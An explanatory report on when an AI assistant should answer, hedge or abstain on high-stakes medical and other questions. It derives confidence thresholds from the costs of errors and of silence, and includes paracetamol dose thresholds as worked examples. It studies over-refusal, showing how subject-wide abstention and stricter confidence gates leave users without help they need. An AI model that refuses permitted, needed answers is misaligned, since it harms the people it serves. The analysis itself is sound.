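# When a general-purpose AI assistant should answer, hedge or abstain on high-stakes questions

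## The three possible responses and what makes a question high-stakes

A general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, takes questions on any subject and replies using a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask these assistants about medicines, chest pain, court deadlines and savings. A question is high-stakes when acting on a wrong answer, or getting no answer, could cause serious loss. The assistant can answer such a question, hedge (answer with stated reservations) or abstain (leave it unanswered). The choice might depend on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm an error would do, or both.

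Suppose a parent tells an assistant that their daughter swallowed some paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets an hour ago, and asks whether she needs to go to hospital. An assistant that answers might write "No, she will be fine at home" or "Yes, take her in now". One that hedges might write that the tablets are probably harmless if the total dose is below a certain amount for her weight, and that the parent should call a poisons line if they aren't sure how many she took. One that abstains might write that it cannot advise on possible overdoses, and perhaps give a telephone number.

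Any of these replies can do harm. A mistaken "no" is the most dangerous because the parent may see no sign that it is wrong. Too much paracetamol damages the liver, but the damage may take up to 24 hours to show, according to Children's Health Queensland's *Paracetamol ingestion*, an Australian guideline for emergency departments. Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Paracetamol poisoning* warns clinicians that most patients who reach hospital within that time have no symptoms. The antidote, acetylcysteine, prevents almost all serious liver injury if treatment starts within eight hours. If a child swallows tablets at ten in the evening, that window closes at six in the morning, when a reassured family will probably still be asleep.

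A mistaken "yes" does less harm, since the child spends a night in an emergency department and has a blood test. But an assistant that sent every such child to hospital would make this mistake often, because most children who swallow something by accident come to no harm, according to University Hospitals Sussex's *Accidental ingestion*. A hedge can fail if a tired parent takes in "probably harmless" but skips the condition, or gets the arithmetic wrong. If the assistant abstains, the parent still has to decide what to do while time passes. Without expert help "too many people just guess", according to National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL*, and some make needless emergency visits while others stay at home when they should have seen a doctor.

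### Exact definitions and borderline cases

An assistant answers when it commits to one reply to the question asked, without qualification. It hedges when it gives an answer but qualifies it with stated uncertainty, conditions, alternatives or advice to check. It abstains when it gives no answer to the question asked, whether or not it points to another source of help. A response is a hedge rather than an abstention if it still makes a claim that could prove right or wrong once the qualifications are removed.

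Much of the vocabulary comes from *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues. It defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum from 0, where the system returns its full answer, to 1, where it fully abstains, with partial abstention in between. The survey also lists five ways a model's wording can signal abstention: it says it cannot assist, refutes the query, offers several perspectives without choosing, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge or certainty.

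On that scale, a hedge is a partial abstention. Here it counts as an answer, and its errors count as errors, because people act on the claim despite the disclaimer. A parent who reads "I'm not a doctor, but four tablets should be fine" will give the child four tablets, and if the claim is wrong, the disclaimer will not prevent harm to the child's liver.

The same test applies to an answer buried in disclaimers. A reply with five sentences of caution and one usable claim is a hedge, but without that claim it is an abstention, however helpful the tone. The hedge is a poor one if the same caution would appear around any medical claim, because the parent then learns nothing from it about this one. A reply that gives general facts about paracetamol safety instead of addressing this child is also an abstention by the present definition, because the parent still has no answer. Wen and colleagues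 would instead class that reply as a failure to follow instructions.

Referrals are harder to classify because the same referral can be an abstention or an answer, depending on the question. "Contact NHS 111" (the British health service's urgent advice line) doesn't answer whether the girl needs hospital, so here it is an abstention with a referral. If the parent had asked "What should I do now?", it would be a complete and good answer. The NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* advises anyone who has given a child more than the packet allows to get help from 111, by telephone if the child is under five, and gives no toxic dose for parents to check against. Scoring every referral as a refusal would therefore fail the NHS's own guidance, while scoring every referral as a correct answer would give full marks to an assistant that sent every question to 111.

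A clarifying question ("How many tablets, what strength, and what does she weigh?") is an abstention when it is asked, because it gives no answer yet. The exchange should be judged by how it ends, and it contains an answer only if the parent supplies the facts and gets a usable reply. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that abstention should be a step towards getting more information, not the end of the conversation.

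### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

Confidence, written *p*, is the estimated probability that the candidate answer is correct. A confidence gate is a rule, inside or outside the model, that releases an answer only when *p* exceeds a threshold. The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer or no answer would do. A gate's performance is described by its coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

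Take ten questions like the parent's. The assistant drafts an answer to each, and an expert later checks all ten drafts. Seven prove correct, and the assistant's confidence in those was 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Three prove wrong, with confidence of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. Three settings of the gate give these results:

| Gate releases answers with *p* above | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
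|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 3 |

Raising the confidence threshold blocks correct answers as well as wrong ones. Any threshold high enough to block the wrong answer at 0.85 also blocks the correct answers at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50. Error rate and coverage mean little on their own, because a system can avoid all errors by never answering and reach perfect coverage by always answering.

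Wen and colleagues use the same definition of coverage, and their "reliable accuracy" is one minus selective risk. They count any answer to a question the model should have abstained on as wrong, even if the answer sounds sensible. They also list a combined score, effective reliability, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, all divided by the number of questions. In the example, it is 0.4 without a gate, 0.5 with the gate at 0.65 and 0.4 with the gate at 0.90. But this score gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, which is much better suited to a quiz than to questions about an overdose.

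### Four reasons to withhold an answer

The assistant may not know the answer. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about the occupation of a little-known person, about whom a model has seen little text. In the parent's case, the assistant might not know the toxic dose or which country's guideline applies.

A question can also lack information that any answer needs. "Some tablets" doesn't give an amount, and even a more careful message would leave out a good deal. NHS advice covers paracetamol tablets of 250 mg and 500 mg for children. If the girl weighs 20 kg and took four, the dose is either 50 or 100 mg per kilogram of body weight. *Management of Paracetamol overdose using 12 Hour SNAP regime* (Griffiths, Lazner and colleagues, 2023), a children's hospital guideline from Sussex in England, classes more than 75 mg/kg as significant in a child over six, and more than 150 mg/kg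 in a child under six. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde also uses 75 mg/kg from age six, as the dose below which serious toxicity is unlikely. The Queensland threshold for ordinary tablets is 200 mg/kg at either age. Four 500 mg tablets would therefore put a 20 kg seven-year-old in Sussex above the threshold for hospital assessment, while a five-year-old of the same weight there, or either child in Queensland, would be below it.

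A confident model can get one of the thresholds right, fill in a strength and an age that the user never gave, and fluently answer a different question from the one asked. Wen and colleagues point out that model confidence does not easily capture whether a query is answerable at all. Missing facts do not always rule out an answer, however. When clinicians are unsure of the quantity, Children's Health Queensland has them assume the largest amount the child could have taken, which gives a cautious estimate.

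Sometimes a question rests on a false premise. Suppose the parent writes instead, "It's been three hours and she seems well, so it's out of her system. When can she have her next dose?" A child who seems well after three hours may still have a toxic amount in her blood, and a reply that only gave the dose interval would leave the parent believing the danger had passed. The assistant should correct that belief and withhold the interval.

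The last reason is that the asker may misuse the answer. A worried parent might ask what dose of a drug is toxic, but so might someone contemplating self-harm. Raising a confidence threshold would not help when misuse is the risk, because a more accurate answer is then more harmful. Developers instead handle such cases with rules about content and intent. This report therefore covers ignorance, missing information and false premises, and discusses misuse only where it affects how an assistant should handle them.

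Wen and colleagues sort the field into three perspectives: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values, which covers misuse. In their formal model, each perspective yields a score between 0 and 1 for how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, or how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, a function that the designer chooses, perhaps a weighted average or a set of thresholds, combines the scores into a decision. The formula has no separate term for the harm done by a wrong answer or by abstaining. A designer who wants a stricter standard for questions about a possible overdose than for film recommendations has to build that into the combining function, and the survey doesn't specify how.

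### Why a general-purpose assistant has the harder task

Software that decides when to answer already exists for poisonings. The National Capital Poison Center's webPOISONCONTROL, a free American tool, tells users whether to stay home, go to an emergency department or call a poison centre. In *webPOISONCONTROL*, Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske (2016) studied a version that first required users to confirm that the person was between 6 months and 79 years old, was not pregnant or suicidal, had no symptoms or serious illness, and had swallowed only one substance. Users then entered age, sex, product, amount, time and, where needed, weight. Toxicologists had written more than 1,200 algorithms for the tool, one per ingredient, each with its dose thresholds and the reasons for them. The tool now has more than 3,000 algorithms.

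In the study's 9,256 cases, the tool advised users to stay home in 73.3%, go to an emergency department in 2.1% and call a poison centre in the remaining 24.5%. The poison centre cases count as abstentions with a referral, so coverage was about 75%. Toxicologists reviewed every case and found no error in the calculations. Selective risk is harder to establish because users reported back on only 2,118 of the 6,787 cases sent home, and the outcomes of the other 4,669 are unknown. The reported cases included no deaths or major effects and 29 moderate effects. These results are encouraging, but the tool's owner supported the authors, and the entry questions had already made the cases simpler.

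The tool depends heavily on those entry questions. The designers knew what users would ask about and what facts the answer needed, and they could decide how cautious to be for each drug. They set separate thresholds for the public and for poison-centre staff. The staff threshold was often higher, so a dose that prompts a parent to phone for help may not worry a specialist. When expert reviewers found the thresholds too low, the team raised them.

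The developer of a general-purpose assistant can do little of this. The next message may be about medicine, housing or tax, and it arrives as free text containing only the facts the writer thought to mention. "How much paracetamol is too much for a 20 kg child?" could come from a pharmacy student studying for an exam or from a parent who has found an empty packet, and the same wrong answer would have very different consequences for each. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting users in the United States connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The assistant may then know more about users who connect them, but it still won't know how many tablets are missing from the packet unless the parent mentions it.

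More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and healthcare accounts for more than 5% of all its messages, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, which the company defines as 8 am to 5 pm. Those hours leave out 15 of the day's 24, so the figure is weak evidence of special demand at night, but it does mean that a large share of users ask when their usual clinic is closed. Most of these people are presumably not facing an emergency, but if one in a thousand asked a high-stakes question, that would still be 40,000 people a day.

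OpenAI also argues, in a passage on how the US Food and Drug Administration should regulate consumer medical AI, that testing such a product on every potential disease is neither feasible nor necessary. The company has an interest in lighter testing, and its claim that such testing is unnecessary needs evidence. The claim that it isn't feasible is easier to accept, especially for an assistant that also handles legal and financial questions. Nobody can set a threshold for every question in advance, as the toxicologists did for every ingredient. Any rule for when the assistant should answer has to use the assistant's own estimates of how likely its answer to a new question is to be right, and how much the person could lose if it answers wrongly or doesn't answer.

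## How the costs of errors and of silence set a confidence threshold

Once an assistant has those estimates, the rule for using them takes a few lines of algebra. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user. A wrong answer costs *L* in the same units, and getting no answer costs *C*. The assistant has drafted an answer that is correct with probability *p*. If it gives that answer, the user gains 1 with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value of answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The value of abstaining is −*C*, however good the draft. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

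*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*C*

Gathering the terms in *p* gives (1 + *L*)*p* ≥ *L* − *C*, and dividing by 1 + *L* gives

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the rule in this form for a test of 20 language models. Some values show how it behaves:

| Cost of an error, *L* | Cost of abstaining, *C* | Threshold, *t* |
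|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 (always answer) |

When a wrong answer leaves the user no worse off than silence would (*L* ≤ *C*), the assistant should always answer. Raising the cost of silence from 0 to 2 lowers the confidence threshold by 20 percentage points when an error costs 9, but by only two points when an error costs 99.

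The harm from silence depends largely on what other help is available. It is small for a parent who can reach a poisons line in two minutes, and larger for one who can't. Lei and colleagues use *C* for the burden of the follow-up work that an unnecessary refusal creates. They set it at 2 for their main results, then recomputed the ranking of the models with values from 0 to 64. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refuses often, ranked near the top when *C* was 0 and fell as *C* rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which answers more, moved up.

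Higher stakes don't raise the threshold if the benefit of a right answer and the harms of an error and of silence all grow in proportion. If a right answer has a value of 50, a wrong one −100 and silence 0, the threshold is 100/150, or 0.67, the same as with values of 1, −2 and 0. A question needs a high threshold when an error would do much more harm than a right answer would do good.

Take again the ten drafted answers to questions like the parent's, of which seven were right and three wrong. With an error costing 9, the total scores are:

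| Gate releases answers with *p* above | Right / wrong / withheld | Score if *C* = 0 | Score if *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 7 / 3 / 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.65 | 6 / 1 / 3 | −3 | −9 |
| 0.90 | 4 / 0 / 6 | +4 | −8 |
| No answers released | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 | −20 |

If silence carries no penalty, only the gate at 0.90 scores higher than an assistant that answers nothing. If the penalty is 2 points, both gates score well above that assistant. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.70, which releases the same seven answers as the gate at 0.65. It scores one point less than the gate at 0.90 because a draft with confidence of 0.85 was wrong. The rule gives the best average result over many questions if the confidence figures are accurate, but it can do worse than another threshold in a batch of ten.

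The value of answering minus the value of abstaining is (1 + *L*)(*p* − *t*), and the size of this difference is the loss from making the wrong choice. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the version with *C* = 0 to measure what a model loses by answering when it should have abstained. At a confidence of 0.85, that loss is 0.5 if the penalty for an error is 9, and 14 if the penalty is 99.

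### Chow's reject rule and its later forms

Engineers had met this problem long before in pattern recognition, where a machine can reject an unclear case instead of classifying it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for doing so. The machine finds the most probable class and rejects the case if that class's probability is below a fixed threshold. If an error carries a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of *d* and a correct classification no loss, the threshold is 1 − *d*. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this formulation, in which the machine minimises its total expected loss from errors and rejections.

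Chow also showed that if a machine follows the rule, its error rate can be calculated from its reject rates at different thresholds. An operator could therefore estimate the error rate without checking the machine's answers, but only if the machine's probabilities are exact.

Work on language models applies Chow's rule to test scores and training rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the payoffs in the instructions to each test question, so that the model has the information to determine how confident it should be before answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, that turns the same payoffs into rewards and varies the threshold at random during training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026)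 shows that a penalty for errors is equivalent to a reward for abstaining.

| Source | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | 0 | −1 | −*d* | 1 − *d* |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | 1 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | 0 | *t* |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | −*λ* | 0 | *λ*/(1 + *λ*) |
| Kalai and colleagues, abstention rewarded | 1 | 0 | *t* | *t* |
| Lei and colleagues | 1 | −*L* | −*C* | (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*) |

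These rules agree because adding the same number to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, changes no decision. Adding *L* to each payoff in the last row and dividing by 1 + *L* makes a correct answer worth 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). The threshold is the value of abstaining on this scale. A designer who finds *L* and *C* hard to put numbers on can instead ask how likely an answer would have to be right before a user should prefer it to no answer.

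(Anyone who checks the arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* will find a slip. The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure that Kalai and colleagues use.)

### The treatment threshold in medicine

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor who has no more tests to order should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. There are four possible outcomes, since the patient may or may not have the disease and the doctor may or may not treat it. The net benefit, *B*, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The net harm, *H*, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is for having been treated. If *q* is the probability of disease, the doctor should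 treat when *qB* is at least (1 − *q*)*H*, which means when

*q* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The confidence threshold can be very low. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated the threshold for treating malaria in patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso, at first counting only deaths. They assumed that the drugs kill one patient in 10,000, which is probably an overestimate, and that untreated malaria kills 3.7% of the children under five who have it. Treating and not treating then do equal harm when the probability of malaria is 0.0001/0.037, or about 0.3%. In the dry season, malaria causes only 3.2% of fevers in these children, but that is still above the threshold. A nurse without a test should therefore treat all of them for malaria, even though about 97 in 100 will have a different illness.

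Older patients rarely die of malaria there, even untreated. Their threshold is 7.1%, and a dry-season probability of 1.7% falls well short of it. Money changes the answer too. Once Bisoffi and colleagues included the price of the drugs, the children's threshold became 1.1% or 5.4%, depending on the value they placed on averting a death, and at 5.4% the nurse should no longer treat the dry-season child. (A rapid test splits the single threshold in two, with testing worthwhile in between. An assistant's clarifying questions raise the same possibility.)

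Severe disease doesn't always justify acting on a small probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lung lesion, for which doctors want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy. Malaria and lung cancer can both kill, but unnecessary chemotherapy does far more harm than unnecessary malaria treatment.

The formula for answering has the same algebra as the medical formula, with "the draft answer is correct" replacing "the patient has the disease" and "answer" replacing "treat". Compared with silence, answering gains 1 + *C* when the draft is right and loses *L* − *C* when it is wrong. Substituting these for *B* and *H* gives a threshold of (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). The medical formula uses the probability of disease, while this one uses the probability that the draft is correct, and this difference can reverse the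 advice a user gets.

### The probability of being right and the probability of danger

Suppose someone describes chest pain and asks whether to go to hospital. The model assigns an 8% probability to an emergency. Staying at home during a real emergency would do 100 units of harm, and a needless visit would do 2.

| Advice | Cost if an emergency (8%) | Cost if harmless (92%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
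| "Stay home" | 100 | 0 | 8.00 |
| "Go now" | 0 | 2 | 1.84 |

The treatment threshold is 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%. The risk is four times that, so the best response is firm advice to go, although the pain is probably harmless.

A gate based only on how likely the diagnosis is to be correct cannot produce the advice to "go now". The model's most likely diagnosis is "harmless", with confidence of 0.92. A gate set at 0.90 releases it, and the user stays at home at an expected cost of 8. A gate set at 0.99 withholds it, and the user has to guess. If half of such users go to hospital, silence has an expected cost of 4.92, which is better than the reassurance but much worse than "go now". The diagnosis "emergency" has confidence of only 0.08 and fails at either setting, so a stricter gate can prevent false reassurance but cannot lead the assistant to recommend seeking care.

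The assistant can give clear advice without claiming to know the diagnosis. It could write, "Go to an emergency department now. This is more likely to be something minor, but the chance of a heart problem is too high to wait." A confidence gate could handle the question if *p* were the probability that this recommendation is right on the facts given, as a competent clinician would judge it. Scoring the advice by how each case turned out would count "go now" as wrong 92 times in 100, and training a model on those scores would teach it to reassure people.

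Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, apply the medical threshold to emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They argue that the decision should depend on the probability that the patient needs emergency care. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the assistant should refer anyone whose probability exceeds one in eleven. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, it should refer only patients whose probability exceeds ten in eleven. Hospitals already make such choices in their protocols for stroke and sepsis, which deliberately accept false alarms. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, similarly note that a low probability can count as a high risk when missing a case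 would be very harmful.

Separating the probability from the costs also helps explain bad advice. An assistant that tells the user with chest pain to stay home may have underestimated the risk, perhaps at 1%, or it may have correctly estimated 8% but given too little weight to a missed emergency. Better medical knowledge would correct only the underestimate. Yamin and colleagues point out that a test of a model's default advice cannot distinguish these faults, so they ask for the probability in one query, with no mention of costs, and for the recommendation in another.

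One objection is that such caution fills emergency departments. At a risk of 8%, "go now" produces between eleven and twelve needless visits for every real emergency. If crowding or a long journey raised the cost of a needless visit from 2 to 10, the threshold would rise to 9%, and "stay home" would become the better advice, with an expected cost of 8 against 9.2 for "go now". The conclusion depends on the costs, and who should set them is a separate question. But a developer who objects to the needless visits should openly assign them a higher cost rather than withhold the answer, which leaves each user to guess.

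### What changes when the assumptions fail

Both formulas rely on four assumptions that don't fully hold for real questions: an answer is simply right or wrong, the costs are known, only the average outcome matters, and users act on what they read.

Wrongly saying "she'll be fine at home" might cost 100, and wrongly saying "take her in now" only 2. If a correct answer is worth 1 and silence is worth 0, the reassuring draft needs confidence of 0.99 and the cautious one 0.67. The threshold therefore depends on the draft answer, and a single threshold for the question would be too strict for one draft or too lax for the other. A long reply may also be only partly wrong, with nine sound sentences and one wrong dose. No single probability of being correct describes such a reply, so the assistant would have to weigh each possible error by its probability and cost.

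Lei and colleagues award +1 for declining a question that lacks a vital fact or rests on a false premise, the same as for a correct answer. If a question has probability *u* of being this kind, their payoffs imply a threshold of (*L* − *C* + *u*(1 + *C*))/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *C* = 2, *u* = 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.76. It also caps *p* at 0.80, which means few drafts would pass.

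Suppose that nine in ten people who ask how much paracetamol is too much for a 20 kg child are students, for whom an error costs 1, and one in ten is a worried parent, for whom it costs 99. The average cost of an error is then 10.8, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.92 if silence costs nothing. That is close to the threshold for parents alone, 0.99, and far above the one for students alone, 0.50. A few users in danger can therefore justify a strict threshold for everyone who asks the same question, unless the assistant can find out which kind of user is asking.

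*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a penalty based on real-world harm ideal but impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It instead proposes stating a threshold in each question, even an arbitrary one. This is reasonable for an exam, where everyone can see the rules, but it gives no basis for setting a deployed assistant's threshold at 0.90 rather than 0.99. The harms of error and of silence also change while people wait. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold changes as a patient gets better or worse, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure that threshold. An assistant's confidence threshold may likewise need to change during a conversation.

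Even a well-measured cost can mislead if it already includes the probability of the harm, because the probability is then counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe this problem in decisions about recurrent blood clots, where the disease is defined by the very event that treatment should prevent. They avoid it by treating the underlying condition as certain. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk of a clot exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and patients dread both equally, the threshold is a clot risk of 2.5%. In the chest pain example, the cost of 100 applies once there is an emergency. A designer who reduced it to 8 because only 8% of such pains are emergencies, and then multiplied by 8% again, would get an expected cost of 0.64 for "stay home". That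 is below the 1.84 for "go now", so the assistant would wrongly advise staying home.

Comparing options by expected cost assumes risk neutrality, so a certain loss of 1 counts as just as bad as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100. Many people would rather accept the certain loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often depart from expected utility, which may partly explain why doctors' actual thresholds differ from those in the model. They also add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease.

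Weighting the worst outcome more heavily moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. Doubling the cost of an error from 9 to 18 raises the confidence needed to answer from 0.90 to 0.95, so the assistant abstains more often. Doubling the cost of a missed emergency from 100 to 200 lowers the probability needed for "go now" from 2% to 1%, so the assistant speaks up more often. A developer who decides to "be more careful" therefore has to specify whether that means abstaining more or speaking up more.

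If users ignore the same share of right and wrong answers, and then do what they would have done without an answer, the threshold doesn't change, though answering matters less. The threshold changes when users treat right and wrong answers differently. With *L* = 9 and *C* = 0, users who discard half of the wrong answers but none of the right ones lower it from 0.90 to 0.82. Users who believe every wrong answer but only half of the right ones raise it to 0.95, which could easily happen if a tired parent finds "she'll be fine" easier to believe than "take her in now".

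Cautious advice is worth less when people disregard it. If only 60% of users with the chest pain follow the advice to go now and the rest stay home, its expected cost rises from 1.84 to 4.30, not much better than the 4.92 for silence. Compliance may also fall with experience. For users at the 2% threshold, the assistant would cause about fifty unnecessary trips for each emergency it caught, and some of those users would probably stay home the next time.

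## Confidence alone, potential harm alone, or both

The threshold formula requires an assistant to estimate three things for every question, from only a few lines of text: how likely its answer is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and how much harm not answering would do. Two simpler rules require fewer estimates. One lets the assistant give any answer above a fixed confidence, whatever the subject, and the other has it avoid dangerous subjects, however confident it is. There are serious arguments for both, and parts of both appear in developers' policies and in law.

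### One threshold for every question

The argument for using confidence alone is that a question's text doesn't reveal the stakes, since the same question can come from a student or a frightened parent. An assistant that tries to infer the stakes will react to surface features, such as a mention of a child, and may treat two people in the same danger differently because they phrase things differently. Users who want a bolder answer can also manipulate the inference by saying the question is for a novel.

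Outsiders can check whether an assistant's confidence is accurate. A tester can collect ten thousand answers that the assistant gave with confidence above 0.90, grade them, and count the errors. If the threshold is the same everywhere, users can learn how far to trust an answer, and a regulator can test the developer's promise without first agreeing on how bad a damaged liver or a lost home is. Much technical work on abstention already takes this approach, according to Wen and colleagues.

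Someone who holds this view can admit that stakes differ between questions and still argue that a single threshold suited to the average question does less damage than separate thresholds based on bad guesses about each question's stakes. Whether that is true depends on how bad the guesses are and how much the stakes vary.

### Withholding by subject

The argument for using harm alone is that an assistant should refer every question in medicine, law and finance to a professional, because one wrong answer in these subjects outweighs dozens of right ones. Confidence estimates are probably least reliable there, since unusual cases are rare in the training text and users leave out decisive facts. A program can recognise a medical question far more easily than it can determine whether its own answer is right. People can also consult professionals in these fields who have training, a duty of care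 and insurance.

Human institutions often restrict who may answer high-stakes questions, however confident those people are. A receptionist at a doctor's surgery may recognise chickenpox after twenty years at the desk, but the practice doesn't let receptionists diagnose rashes. Patients miss some correct advice because of this rule, but it protects them from receptionists who are confident and wrong.

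The argument's weak step is concluding that the assistant should withhold answers because its confidence is untrustworthy. Suppose its confidence scores are no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The developer can still measure how often its answers in a subject are right overall. If 96% are right, and the penalty is 49 for an error and 2 for silence, the threshold is 0.94 and the assistant should answer every question in the subject. If the penalty for an error is 99, the threshold is 0.97 and it should answer none. Uninformative confidence scores therefore support an all-or-nothing policy for each subject, but to justify answering nothing, the developer also needs evidence that overall accuracy is too low for the penalties involved, and has to check that accuracy again with every new model.

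### Four test cases

Four questions show how the rules differ.

- Someone asks which film ended with a particular song. The assistant has a decent guess and little would follow from an error.
- Someone asks whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- An adult with toothache has thrown away the packet and asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets are safe in a day. The usual limit for adults is eight in 24 hours, and the assistant is almost certain of it. A wrong figure could damage the person's liver.
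- A sailor two days from port, with a broken radio, asks an assistant running on a laptop which antibiotic in the ship's medicine chest to give a crew mate with a spreading infection. The assistant has a best guess but isn't sure of it. If it stays silent, the sailor will pick one.

The numbers below are illustrative. A correct answer is worth 1 in each row, so values can't be added across rows. The fixed threshold is 0.90, and the subject rule withholds all medical answers.

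| Question | *p* | *L* | *C* | Threshold from costs | Value with fixed threshold | Value with subject rule | Value weighing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Capital | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Tablets | 0.995 | 49 | 2 | 0.94 | +0.75 | −2 | +0.75 |
| Ship | 0.70 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 | −6 | −6 | −2 |

(The sailor's *L* is lower than the toothache sufferer's because a right answer is worth so much more at sea, and the costs are multiples of that worth.)

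Under the fixed threshold, the assistant withholds a harmless guess about a film, which is merely annoying. On the ship, the same threshold does real damage, because a 70% chance of the right drug is much better than whatever the sailor would choose alone. The subject rule works well for trivia, but it stops the assistant from giving the tablet limit, which is printed on every packet, to someone in pain who is about to guess. It also fails the sailor, because the assistant recommends professionals the sailor can't reach.

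Lowering the fixed threshold to 0.50 would fix all four cases, but it would fail if the sailor asked the same question in port, with a pharmacy across the quay. Not answering would do no harm there, so the threshold rises to 0.90. Answering has an expected value of −2, compared with 0 for sending the sailor to the pharmacist. The draft answer, the assistant's confidence and the harm from a wrong drug are the same as at sea, where answering was better. No rule based on confidence alone, the subject alone or the harm from an error alone can produce both decisions.

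An assistant should therefore weigh both confidence and potential harm. People act on its answers, and the results depend on whether the answer is right, how bad an error would be, and what they would have done without it. Leaving out any of these means assuming a value for it. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.90 with no penalty for abstaining implies that every error, whether about films or drugs, is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. The subject rule implies that confidence carries no useful information and that the person can get help elsewhere.

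### Can an assistant guess the stakes?

Rules based on confidence alone or potential harm alone rely on implicit estimates of the consequences of a mistake, while a rule that combines them makes those estimates explicit. A critic can fairly reply that an explicit estimate may still be wrong. For example, an assistant might mistake a question from someone in crisis for a homework question.

How much this matters depends on how close the decision is. If the penalty for silence is 2, the assistant should state the tablet limit for any error penalty up to 599, so an estimate of 49 could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. On the ship, answering is better than silence for any error penalty up to about 22. The assistant doesn't need precise figures in either case.

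In closer cases, misjudging the harm of a wrong answer can lead to large losses. Overestimating that harm, as cautious people tend to recommend, is safe only when withholding the answer does little harm. Suppose a draft has a confidence of 0.95, a correct answer is worth 1, and silence is worth 0. A designer who assumes that a wrong answer is worth −9 when it is really worth −99 will release the draft, with an expected value of −4 instead of 0. One who makes the opposite mistake will withhold it and lose 0.5. Now suppose that silence is really worth −4 to the user, but the designer has treated it as 0. Underestimating the harm of a wrong answer then loses nothing, because answering and silence both have a value of −4, while overestimating it loses 4.5.

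An assistant can often learn the stakes from what the user says (the sailor would surely mention being at sea), and it can also ask. A fixed threshold ignores that information. The argument for a fixed threshold is strongest when an unknown user asks a question without any context, but in that case the combined rule also uses a single threshold, set for the likely mix of users.

### Silence leaves no record

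A wrong answer leaves a transcript that the user can complain about, a journalist can publish or a lawyer can use in court. When an assistant declines to answer and the person then guesses badly, usually nobody connects the two events, and the developer doesn't record an incident. A developer who learns from complaints will therefore gradually come to treat abstaining as harmless. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −9 and an abstention −4. The assistant should then answer when its confidence is above 0.50, but a developer who values abstention at 0 will set the threshold at 0.90 and withhold every answer in between.

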